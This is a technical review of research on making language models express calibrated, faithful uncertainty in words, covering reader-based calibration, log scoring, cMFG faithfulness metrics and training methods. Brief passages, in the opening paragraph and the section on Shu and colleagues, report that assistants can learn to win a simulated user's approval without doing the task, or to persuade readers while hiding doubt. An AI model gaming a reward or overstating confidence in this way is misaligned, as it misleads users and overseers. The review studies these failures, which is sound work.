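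Developers now also use simulated users to train assistants on whole conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards an assistant for satisfying a simulated user, which is a different goal from having only right answers accepted. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant can learn to win a poorly calibrated simulator's approval without doing the task. LACIE guards against the worst form of this by checking whether each answer is correct, but among correct answers it still favours those the listener finds convincing.

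## Training on a reader's forecasts: linguistic calibration of long answers

A listener that accepts or rejects a whole reply suits short trivia answers better than paragraphs that make many claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on the probabilities a reader would give to possible answers after reading its paragraph. Their objective can reward any informative wording, but the trained model mostly uses explicit hedges, so the evidence in this section is about explicit hedges unless stated otherwise.

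### Defining calibration by the reader

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a note about a patient, reads it, and later has to decide which condition the patient has. Let *z* be the note, *x* the later question and *f(x, z)* the doctor's forecast, which gives each possible answer *y* a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if the forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version, this means that

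$$P\Bigl(y = \arg\max_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'} \,\Big|\, \max_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'} = \beta\Bigr) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta$$

Notes are linguistically calibrated if, when a doctor who reads them is 70% sure of a diagnosis, that diagnosis is right 70% of the time. A stricter version applies to the whole forecast, including the less likely diagnoses.

Under this definition, calibration depends on the reader as well as the model. If one doctor reads "likely" as 60% and another reads it as 80%, the same notes may be calibrated for only one of them.

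The definition is also useful for making decisions. Suppose the doctor's loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.3 for admitting ignorance. The doctor should then commit to a diagnosis only when at least 70% sure. Using a theorem that Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proved in 2021, Band and colleagues show that no other cut-off would do better on average if the forecasts are calibrated. Calibrated forecasts also let the doctor calculate the expected loss in advance.

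### Why honest probabilities score best

Since calibration alone is not enough, Band and colleagues train with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. Theirs is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

$$S = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

In this example, answer A has a 70% chance of being right, given what the model knows, and answer B has a 30% chance. The model can word its text to make the reader either more or less confident in A. The last column shows a naive alternative that uses the probability itself as the reward instead of its logarithm.

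| Reader's probability for A | Log score if A is right | Log score if B is right | Expected log score | Expected naive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 | 0.70 |

For a reader's probability *r*, the expected log score is 0.7 ln *r* + 0.3 ln(1 − *r*), which peaks at *r* = 0.7, the only point where its slope is zero. The naive score keeps rising as the reader becomes surer, so it would train a model to exaggerate.

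The log score also rewards discrimination. Of the ten answers in the first section, five had a confidence of 0.8 and five had 0.4. A reader would be perfectly calibrated either by using those two numbers to forecast whether each answer is right or by always forecasting 0.6, but the first method scores better, averaging −0.59 against −0.67.

### From eight drafts to one hedged paragraph

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Claude 2 turned trivia questions from TriviaQA into requests for a paragraph, and Llama wrote eight drafts for each request. Claude then merged the drafts into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how many drafts made each claim. If six of the eight named the same band, the merged paragraph might give that band a 75% chance of being correct. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of these requests taught Llama to write such paragraphs without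 first writing several drafts.

This step ties the wording to the model's internal confidence, measured by how much its samples agree. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) later supported using samples. It found that even reasoning models struggled to describe the range of answers they might give, whereas summaries of actual samples described it faithfully.

The researchers next built a reader. They had Claude read paragraphs and make forecasts, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. Reinforcement learning requires a forecast for every trial paragraph, which would be slow and expensive to get from Claude or from people, so they trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. Together they form the surrogate reader, $\tilde f$.

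Llama then wrote new paragraphs and received a reward for each. Apart from a constant, the reward was

$$\ln \tilde f(x,z)_y \;-\; \lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'} \tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr| \;-\; \beta \ln\frac{\pi(z\mid q)}{\pi_0(z\mid q)}$$

where *q* is the request, π is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this step. The middle term penalises forecasts that don't add up to 1. The last keeps the model close to its starting point, so that it can't drift into odd text that only the surrogate finds informative.

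One test question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (a silencer). A version of Llama trained only for accuracy credited him with the machine gun, without hedging. The calibrated model gave the Maxim gun a 50% chance, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%, wrongly treating the first and last as separate answers, since the Maxim gun is a machine gun. A reader who adopts those percentages still scores ln 0.25, or −1.39. A reader who believes the accuracy-trained model's answer gives the silencer no chance and scores −9.2, even with the researchers' cap on the penalty.

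### Calibration and accuracy

The main baseline used the same Llama model and the same trivia data, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph gave the right answer. Each cell below shows accuracy (how often the reader's top answer was right) and then ECE. For biographies, both figures are for individual claims. Claude made the forecasts in every row except the one for human readers.

| Test | Trained for accuracy | Merged drafts only | Merged drafts, then reader's score |
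|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63%, 0.37 | 61%, 0.17 | 65%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60%, 0.40 | 57%, 0.16 | 60%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 64%, 0.36 | 62%, 0.16 | 66%, 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 | 57%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.39 | 39%, 0.34 |
| Biographies | 40%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.30 | 47%, 0.27 |

The calibrated model was at least as accurate as the baseline on every test and had a much lower ECE. On TriviaQA, its ECE of 0.11 matched that of the merged drafts, which take eight samples and a call to Claude for each answer. GPT-4 was far more accurate, at 78%, but had an ECE of 0.21 when asked to include probabilities. Adding eight example summaries to the prompt cut that to 0.12, close to the calibrated model's ECE, without any training.

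Most of the improvement in calibration came before training used the surrogate reader's score. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.39 after fine-tuning on ordinary paragraphs and 0.17 after fine-tuning on merged drafts, and this drop was about four fifths of the total reduction. The reader's score accounted for a larger share of the reduction on SciQ, about two fifths. It also raised accuracy on TriviaQA by nearly 4 points.

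The large gap in ECE between the calibrated model and the baseline depends partly on Band and colleagues' assumption that a reader of unhedged text is 100% sure, which makes the baseline's ECE equal to its error rate. Readers in the Irvine experiments gave unhedged explanations a confidence of about 0.76 on average. A reader who gave 0.76 to every baseline paragraph on TriviaQA would have an ECE of only 0.13, close to the calibrated model's 0.11. The case for the hedges would then depend on whether they help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper doesn't report AUC, which would measure this, but its charts show that confidence varies widely and accuracy rises with it, so the hedges do carry information about individual answers.

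Calibration transferred only partly to new subjects. ECE doubled on science exams and tripled on biomedical questions, though it stayed well below the baseline's. When asked which GTPases (a family of enzymes) are required for amino acids to activate the protein complex mTORC1, the model gave a 70% chance to mTORC1 itself and 10% to the correct answer, the Rag GTPases.

Biographies were a harder test because the model had never trained on them and the researchers scored every claim. In training, each paragraph's reward came from one question, so it did not directly score the confidence statements attached to other claims. Training on the reader's score still improved ECE slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27. Accuracy also rose, but Band and colleagues attribute the advantage of merged drafts over the baseline to a larger share of less precise claims. The method therefore seems to have made some answers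 less specific, which is an implicit cue of lower confidence, although the researchers did not ask for this.

### What the human test measured

The human readers in the table judged one paragraph from each of three models on 1,008 trivia questions. Their results were close to Claude's, but their task was closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what to trust. They were instructed to take the text literally and ignore their own knowledge. They also saw the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer matched it.

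The researchers also selected readers strictly. Of 117 people who tried a sample question, 32 gave the expected response, and the researchers hired the best 15 after an hour-long test. They later dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply, and discarded their work. Even then, the correlation between human and Claude readings of the calibrated model's confidence was only 0.63.

The test therefore shows that careful people can extract roughly the right probabilities from these paragraphs. It doesn't show whether ordinary readers would notice a stated 75% in the middle of a paragraph or believe it, or how much readers differ in this.

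### Why the model learned to write percentages

In principle, the reader's score rewards a model for naming fewer details or writing more tentatively, as long as the forecast improves. In practice, the model stated its confidence explicitly, with phrases like "I estimate with 75% likelihood". All seven sentences in its paragraph about tanagers, a family of birds, contain a statement of confidence. Many of its paragraphs also end with a platitude presented as certain, such as that a classic tale is beloved by generations of readers. No training question covered such claims, so including them did not lower the score.

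The percentages probably come from the training set-up. The merged drafts already contained explicit hedges, the surrogate was trained on similar text, and the penalty for drifting kept the model's answers close to that style. The model can be rewarded for an implicit cue only if the surrogate responds to it.

People respond to cues that a literal reader would miss. In a study of 210 people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read messages from a worker who had been told to place a puzzle piece, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the placement was to be correct. With generic messages, they rated right and wrong placements the same. With hedged messages, they rated right placements 28 points higher than wrong ones. With more descriptive messages the difference was 17 points, although these messages sounded no less confident than the generic ones. The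 description probably let participants check the placement against the instruction. A surrogate that treats all unhedged text as certain would not reward the added description.

Band and colleagues acknowledge that their model's hedges are mostly unambiguous and leave vaguer phrases to future work. Better surrogates for interpreting those phrases seem feasible. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that a small model trained to convert hedged sentences into probabilities made substantially smaller errors than large models prompted to do the same.

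### What later work kept

The experiments date from 2024, and Llama 2 7B is far behind current models. No later study seems to have trained a frontier model to write calibrated paragraphs this way, but researchers have adopted parts of the method.

In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) applied the reader-based definition of calibration to systems that look up documents before answering. They objected that the original method requires fine-tuning three models and relies on an unstable form of reinforcement learning. Their system shows the predicted chance that a simulated user will decide correctly as a separate number, without changing the answer's wording. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a method that used a language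 model to rank the documents.

Other researchers kept the scoring rule but applied it to the model's stated confidence instead of a reader's forecasts. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer, and used a logarithmic reward to compare the scores with fact-checks. This method scores every sentence instead of one question per paragraph. They argue that hedges in prose are hard for software to process. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a proper score for the model's stated confidence.

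The link to decisions can survive without a reader. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a reward over users with different tolerances for risk. To see how this works, suppose a user with threshold *t* acts on an answer only if its stated confidence *p* is above *t*, gains 1 − *t* if it is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. With *v* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average over all thresholds is

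$$\int_0^p (v-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v-(p-v)^2\bigr]$$

Apart from the factor of one half, this formula is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, which is the reward derived in the paper. A model that serves both cautious and bold users therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly. But the formula assumes that all users take the stated number at face value.

In the closest successor, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used real people's judgements instead. They collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers about whether short texts were by a person or an AI. They trained a simulator to predict those judgements, then rewarded a model for explanations that raised the predicted share of correct ones. The explanations pointed out features to look for but gave no verdict or confidence level,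 so any effect on readers was implicit. In a randomised experiment, people who saw the explanations were right 63.7% of the time, and the method beat other kinds of training by 8 to 12%.

They aimed for correct decisions, which can conflict with conveying confidence honestly. If the model thinks a text is 70% likely to be by an AI, the logarithmic reward is highest when 70% of readers say it is, and readers would then be right 58% of the time on average. Persuading all of them would raise that to 70%, but it would hide the model's doubt.

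## Matching the model's belief instead of the truth

LACIE and linguistic calibration both reward wording according to whether the answer is right. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models can't separate their errors from their knowledge well enough to remove the errors, so a model's wording should instead match its internal confidence in each claim, whether or not the claim is true. Nearly all the evidence on this approach concerns explicit hedges.

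### The cost of removing errors by abstention

Yona and colleagues consider short factual questions with one clear answer, put to a model that can't look anything up. They argue that models have improved on these questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by learning to tell which facts they lack. An unsure model must therefore either answer and risk an error, or decline and withhold some answers that would have been right.

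To show how large that loss can be, they simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. Right answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped a good deal (AUC 0.71). They adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from the overlap alone. They then had the simulated model decline every question below a confidence threshold, and raised the threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%. By then, the model had also discarded 52% of its right answers.

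The table converts their results to counts per 100 questions, with their estimates for higher AUCs.

| AUC of internal confidence | Right answers discarded | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without abstention | 0% | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

At an AUC of 0.71, the model withholds 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, and 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. Under the same two distributions, cutting errors to 5% of the answers given would require withholding far more right answers, about 97% of them. That figure depends heavily on the shapes the researchers chose for the distributions near 100% confidence.

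Yona and colleagues' review found that published AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. The review found no method with an AUC near 0.95 for questions that depend on knowledge.

The researchers also point to other failures that a lack of discrimination would explain. Probes for truth in a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of questions. Training a model to confess works for deliberate rule-breaking but doesn't carry over to factual errors, perhaps because the model has no record of having made one. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts, most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the more reliable ones declined often and gave fewer right answers. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers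 present the limit as a conjecture.

### Hedged errors and confident errors

They address this by counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge is then a hypothesis that the reader can check. They compare this to the way patients trust a doctor for separating firm diagnoses from guesses, not for knowing everything.

Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.6. If it must avoid errors, it has to withhold all of them, including the 60 that are right. If it can hedge, it can give all 100 and mark them as doubtful. The hedge has to vary with the answer, since using the same hedge on everything would not help readers tell good answers from bad ones.

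Yona and colleagues consider this target achievable because it requires only information the model already has. If the model's confidence is 0.6, it only has to detect that and choose a phrase that conveys 0.6. It doesn't have to detect when it is wrong, as it would to match its wording to the facts. A confident phrase would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and a doubtful phrase would mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

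Hedging leaves the reader to decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who can't check anything and can tolerate very few errors has to ignore the same answers that a cautious model would have withheld. Hedging helps readers who can check a doubtful answer or use a guess that is 60% likely to be right, but only if they notice the hedge. If they miss it, they may accept a wrong answer that an abstaining model would not have given. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also can't fix answers that are confident and wrong.

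### Scoring each claim

The score for faithful uncertainty comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They split a response *R* into its claims. Each claim *A* gets a decisiveness, dec(*A*), which is the probability a reader would give it judging only by the response. It also gets an internal confidence, conf(*A*), which is the share of 20 fresh answers that don't contradict it. Faithfulness is one minus the average distance between the two:

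$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model responds, "Sotorasib is a cancer drug. It targets KRAS G12D," and none of the 20 fresh answers contradicts the first sentence, but 12 contradict the second. The confidence is then 1 for the first sentence and 0.4 for the second. The table shows scores for three ways of wording the response, using made-up ratings of 1 for a statement without a hedge and 0.5 for "I think, but I'm not sure".

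| Wording | Distance for "cancer drug" | Distance for "G12D" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Hedge on the target only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Hedges on both claims | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Hedging a claim the model is sure of hurts the score here almost as much as failing to hedge a doubtful one. The second claim is false because the drug targets G12C, but that doesn't affect the score. Specificity affects the score through the model's confidence. "A mutant form of KRAS" is consistent with both G12C and G12D, so the model could state it without hedging and still be faithful.

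### Averaging across confidence levels

A plain average of these scores would flatter confident models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9 without conveying any doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and give every bin equal weight:

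$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bar F_j$$

The name stands for conditional mean faithful generation, and $\bar F_j$ is the average faithfulness in bin *j*. A model that never hedges now scores about 0.5 no matter how often it is confident, as long as every bin contains some answers.

Researchers usually read 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds that 0 means inverted wording, which sounds surest when the model is least sure. The arithmetic is less tidy. For single-claim answers with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, and decisiveness *d(v)* at confidence *v*, the score is

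$$1 - \int_0^1 |d(v) - v|\,dv$$

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness equals confidence | 1 |
| Every answer sounds 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness is random, with all levels equally likely | 0.67 |
| Every answer sounds certain | 0.5 |
| Decisiveness is one minus confidence | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 is the right baseline for models that never hedge, which is how most behave by default. Once a model hedges, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't show that its hedges follow its confidence, because hedging every answer equally could score above 0.7. Showing that also requires checking whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

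A model whose confidence never drops below 0.6 leaves several bins empty. Depending on how researchers fill those bins, the model can score badly even if its wording is perfectly faithful. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised score, cMFG\*, that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. It puts the same number of answers in each bin and weights each bin by its width.

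The revision also changes the baseline. If confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.8, the middle of that range. In tests on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 0.94 for confidence and 0.97 for decisiveness, and it scored 0.91. It may have scored that high more because it sounded sure throughout than because it expressed doubt when its confidence was lower.

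### How a judge model rates decisiveness

Asking people to rate every claim would be slow, so researchers use another language model as a judge. Its prompt contains example sentences with ratings between 0 and 1, based partly on surveys of how people interpret phrases such as "probably" and "almost certain".

How closely this judge's ratings match people's has varied widely. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared judges' ratings with the probabilities that people gave to those hedges. Ratings from the 2024 set-up correlated with people's at only 0.21, so the earliest scores deserve less weight. Their own set-up, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67 on the short answers and 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness. Gani and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached 0.88 on short answers but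 0.63 on longer texts.

These ratings centre on hedges. Gani and colleagues prompted the judge to pay special attention to hedging words, and their examples give the top rating to both "The answer is 100" and "not enough information". The short-answer check compares the judge's ratings only with people's ratings of the hedges, so it can't show whether the judge overlooks other cues. Agreement may be weaker on longer texts because people also respond to length, detail and tone, but people may also disagree more with each other about longer texts.

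Decisiveness is defined as the probability a reader would give to the claim, so it should include implicit cues such as length and detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva acknowledge that they measured only explicit uncertainty. A one-line answer and a detailed paragraph would probably both get ratings close to 1 if neither contained hedges, yet the Irvine readers trusted longer explanations more. A model could therefore score well on faithfulness while the length and detail of its answers still misled people. Researchers could test this by having a judge rate the long and short explanations from the Irvine experiments and comparing those ratings with the readers' probabilities.

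### Where models stand

The 2024 experiments tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. By default, none of them hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped Gemini Ultra most, raising its score on one set from 0.54 to 0.70. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, and the models hedged some answers they were sure of. Asking them to give less specific answers when unsure made no real difference to the score.

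*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten datasets covering subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics. Without special instructions, average decisiveness was close to 1 even when the models were very uncertain. The correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. All three models were given a prompt designed to improve faithfulness, so their scores without it may be lower.

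| Source | Models and instructions | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona, Aharoni and Geva | Five models, default | cMFG | 0.52–0.57 |
| | Same models, told to hedge when unsure | cMFG | 0.51–0.70 |
| Liu, Yona and colleagues | 16 models, default | cMFG | 0.36–0.54 |
| | Same models, best simple prompt for each dataset | cMFG | 0.50–0.62 |
| Liu, Caciularu and colleagues | GPT-5, special prompt | cMFG\* | 0.61 |
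| | Gemini 3 Flash, special prompt | cMFG\* | 0.66 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, special prompt | cMFG\* | 0.70 |

According to Yona, Geva and Matias, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 for faithfulness. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to make models more faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of the questions correctly and scored 0.70, while small models with specialised training were much less accurate but scored above 0.8. All three of the newest models in the table now have successors.

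### Do models use hedges on a scale of their own?

Models might score low only because they use hedges differently from people. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9 would look unfaithful to a human reader, but someone who learned its habits could still infer its confidence. Liu and Cohan's measurements of the confidence behind each hedge test this possibility, because they don't depend on what people take the hedge to mean.

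They found most phrases stood for nearly the same level of confidence. Within a dataset, the spread of these levels (standard deviation divided by mean) ranged from 0.08 for the two Gemini 3 models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' confidence in individual answers varied much more, generally from 0 to 1.

The ranking of phrases looked more stable across datasets, largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When it was excluded, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader who studied these models could learn to trust unhedged sentences more than hedged ones, but would gain much less from distinguishing "likely" from "possibly".

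### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" as they work through a problem, which might seem to show doubt. Gani and colleagues compared the decisiveness of individual reasoning steps with internal confidence in seven models, on five question sets covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from the model's internal activity, and by regenerating up to 20 steps ten times each and counting how often the new versions agreed.

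Training on long reasoning traces made the models' wording more hesitant without making them less confident. On graduate-level questions, the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, measured by token probability, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. Its cMFG\* fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The model sounded less sure than it was, whereas models usually sound more sure than they are. This finding applies to the reasoning, which chatbots often hide or summarise, and may not apply to the final answer.

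The three measures of confidence also gave different results. On the same traces, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average cMFG\* of 0.78 when confidence was measured by token probability and 0.66 when it was measured by repeated sampling. Across models, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with agreement between samples. Part of that difference may be noise, because a very small model judged whether the samples agreed. Still, it weakens the claim that faithful wording is an easier target because the model already contains the right answer, since developers first have to decide which measure counts as the model's belief.

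### Objections and replies

Some critics worry that work on faithful wording will divert attention from making models more accurate. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that companies have strong reasons to improve accuracy anyway, and that hedges are for the questions models may still get wrong. Improving both accuracy and the expression of uncertainty is better than improving only one.

The two goals need separate attention. In *MetaFaith*, faithfulness was only weakly or moderately related to how well confidence matched accuracy. Gani and colleagues' results include an extreme case on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The small DeepSeek model got 6% right, yet its average decisiveness was 0.68 and its average confidence was 0.65 to 0.73, depending on the measure. The decisiveness of its reasoning roughly matched its confidence, so a developer who looked only at faithfulness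 would miss how often it was wrong.

Another objection is that models may contain a clear signal of truth that current probes can't read. If so, better probes could remove errors without discarding many right answers. Yona and colleagues welcome the search but doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact, and they note that usable confidence signals exist today. The two sides disagree about how far AUC can rise, and a review of existing methods can't settle that. A better probe would also help with hedging, since wording based on it would be more informative. The usual faithfulness score could fall despite that improvement, because it compares wording with agreement between samples, not with the probe.

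A model might also learn to sound unsure without drawing on its internal confidence. For example, it could hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person. Models have usually learned less about obscure people, so this habit would raise the faithfulness score, but it would fail on an obscure person the model has learned a lot about. Yona and colleagues raise this problem and call for causal tests. One approach is to alter a model's internal state and see whether its wording changes to match. Another is to check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model can.

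Fine-tuning could create the same problem. If the training data contains "I don't know" for a fact the model knows, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have. Labels that were right for one version of a model can also be wrong for the next, which may have learned more facts.

Yona and colleagues argue that even a model with access to a search engine needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to decide when a search is worthwhile and how much weight to give a web page that contradicts what it learned in training. They respond to the complaint that users prefer confident answers by arguing that a hedge can be confined to the one date or line of code that is in doubt.

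## Changing the wording by prompt, fine-tuning, rewriting and steering

Researchers have tried to match a model's hedges to its internal confidence with methods that range from changing its instructions to changing its activations. Almost all the evidence concerns explicit hedges, though steering, which changes the activations while the model writes, also affects refusals and sometimes tone.

### Prompting

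The simplest method changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each question. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write such prompts. The most effective kind described the model as an agent good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. Compared with a plain request to hedge, these prompts raised cMFG, the faithfulness score averaged over confidence levels, by up to 0.24. People preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time, and accuracy stayed largely the same.

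To test whether the prompt's talk of self-awareness mattered, the researchers removed it and kept the example phrases. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the plain request, 0.75 with the full prompt and about 0.69 with the phrases alone, so the phrases produced about two thirds of the gain. For the other three models in this test, the share ranged from about half to three quarters. A model could also score at least 0.75 by sounding 50% sure of every answer.

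Liu, Yona and colleagues also tried prompts that allowed implicit cues. Allowing filler words as a sign of doubt raised GPT-4o mini's average score on three question sets from 0.57 to 0.65, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 0.56 to 0.58. Emotional cues helped some models and slightly hurt others. These prompts also included the plain request to hedge, and the judge model weighted hedges most heavily, so the test can't isolate the effect of tone.

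Prompts designed to make confidence match accuracy can make the wording less faithful. One such prompt has the model recall relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. It cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduced faithful uncertainty tuning, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. The internal confidence of each answer is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. A nine-step scale, based on research into how people interpret expressions of uncertainty, matches this number to a phrase. For example, "possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, and "very likely" covers 0.80 to 0.90. Another model adds the phrase to the answer, and the original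 model then trains on the hedged answers.

Wrong answers stay in the training data, with hedges that reflect how often the model gives them. The model learns to express the confidence it already has, and its mix of answers barely changed in the tests. The cMFG score rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, both open models. Adding a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end of the answer led to lower scores of 0.71 and 0.59. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 kept nearly all of its gain on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

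The wording can be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model sometimes replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. More than half of its PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". These phrases score well because they fit the low agreement between samples, but a reader could take the reply as a denial that Michell directed the film. "I'm only guessing, but perhaps Roger Michell" would express the model's low confidence more clearly.

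A fine-tuned model's hedges can also be a useful measure of its confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, hedges from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did better on one set of search questions than both stated confidence numbers and a measure of uncertainty over meaning.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to teach a model to put a confidence score after each sentence. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the response with hedges that match the scores and suit the intended reader.

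During training, the model writes several responses to each question. Each response earns a reward for confidence scores that match the agreement between samples, plus smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and the right format. Training strengthens a response according to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the group's average.

The model also has to predict what share of its own scores are faithful. If $\hat F$ is the prediction and *F* is the true share, the quality of the prediction is

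$$Z = 1-(\hat F-F)^2$$

When a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose that part is 0.2 and 80% of the scores are faithful. If the model predicted 80%, *Z* is 1 and the faithfulness part doubles to 0.4. If it predicted 20%, *Z* is 0.64 and the part rises to 0.33. Less faithful responses get no multiplier, so a model gains nothing by correctly predicting that it did badly.

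The researchers trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets. The table gives average faithfulness, measured by the revised score cMFG\*, followed by accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60, 31% | 0.54, 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67, 28% | 0.63, 51% |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66, 31% | 0.67, 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77, 40% | 0.51, 59% |
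| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84, 41% | 0.83, 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as words | 0.82, 41% | 0.83, 57% |

The paper's headline gain of 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. The gain for Llama was 9%, and the Llama model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had internal confidence that predicted accuracy better (a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.26).

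The choice of training questions mattered a lot. The researchers took half from those where the model rated its own wording most faithful and half from those where its rating was lowest. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.76 but its accuracy fell to 23%.

Faithful uncertainty tuning did worse here than in its original tests, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues suggest that the method mainly works on questions like those in its training data. Their Qwen results don't fit that explanation well, since the tuned model scored lower on PopQA, which it was trained on (0.57), than on competition mathematics (0.66). They also ran the rival methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

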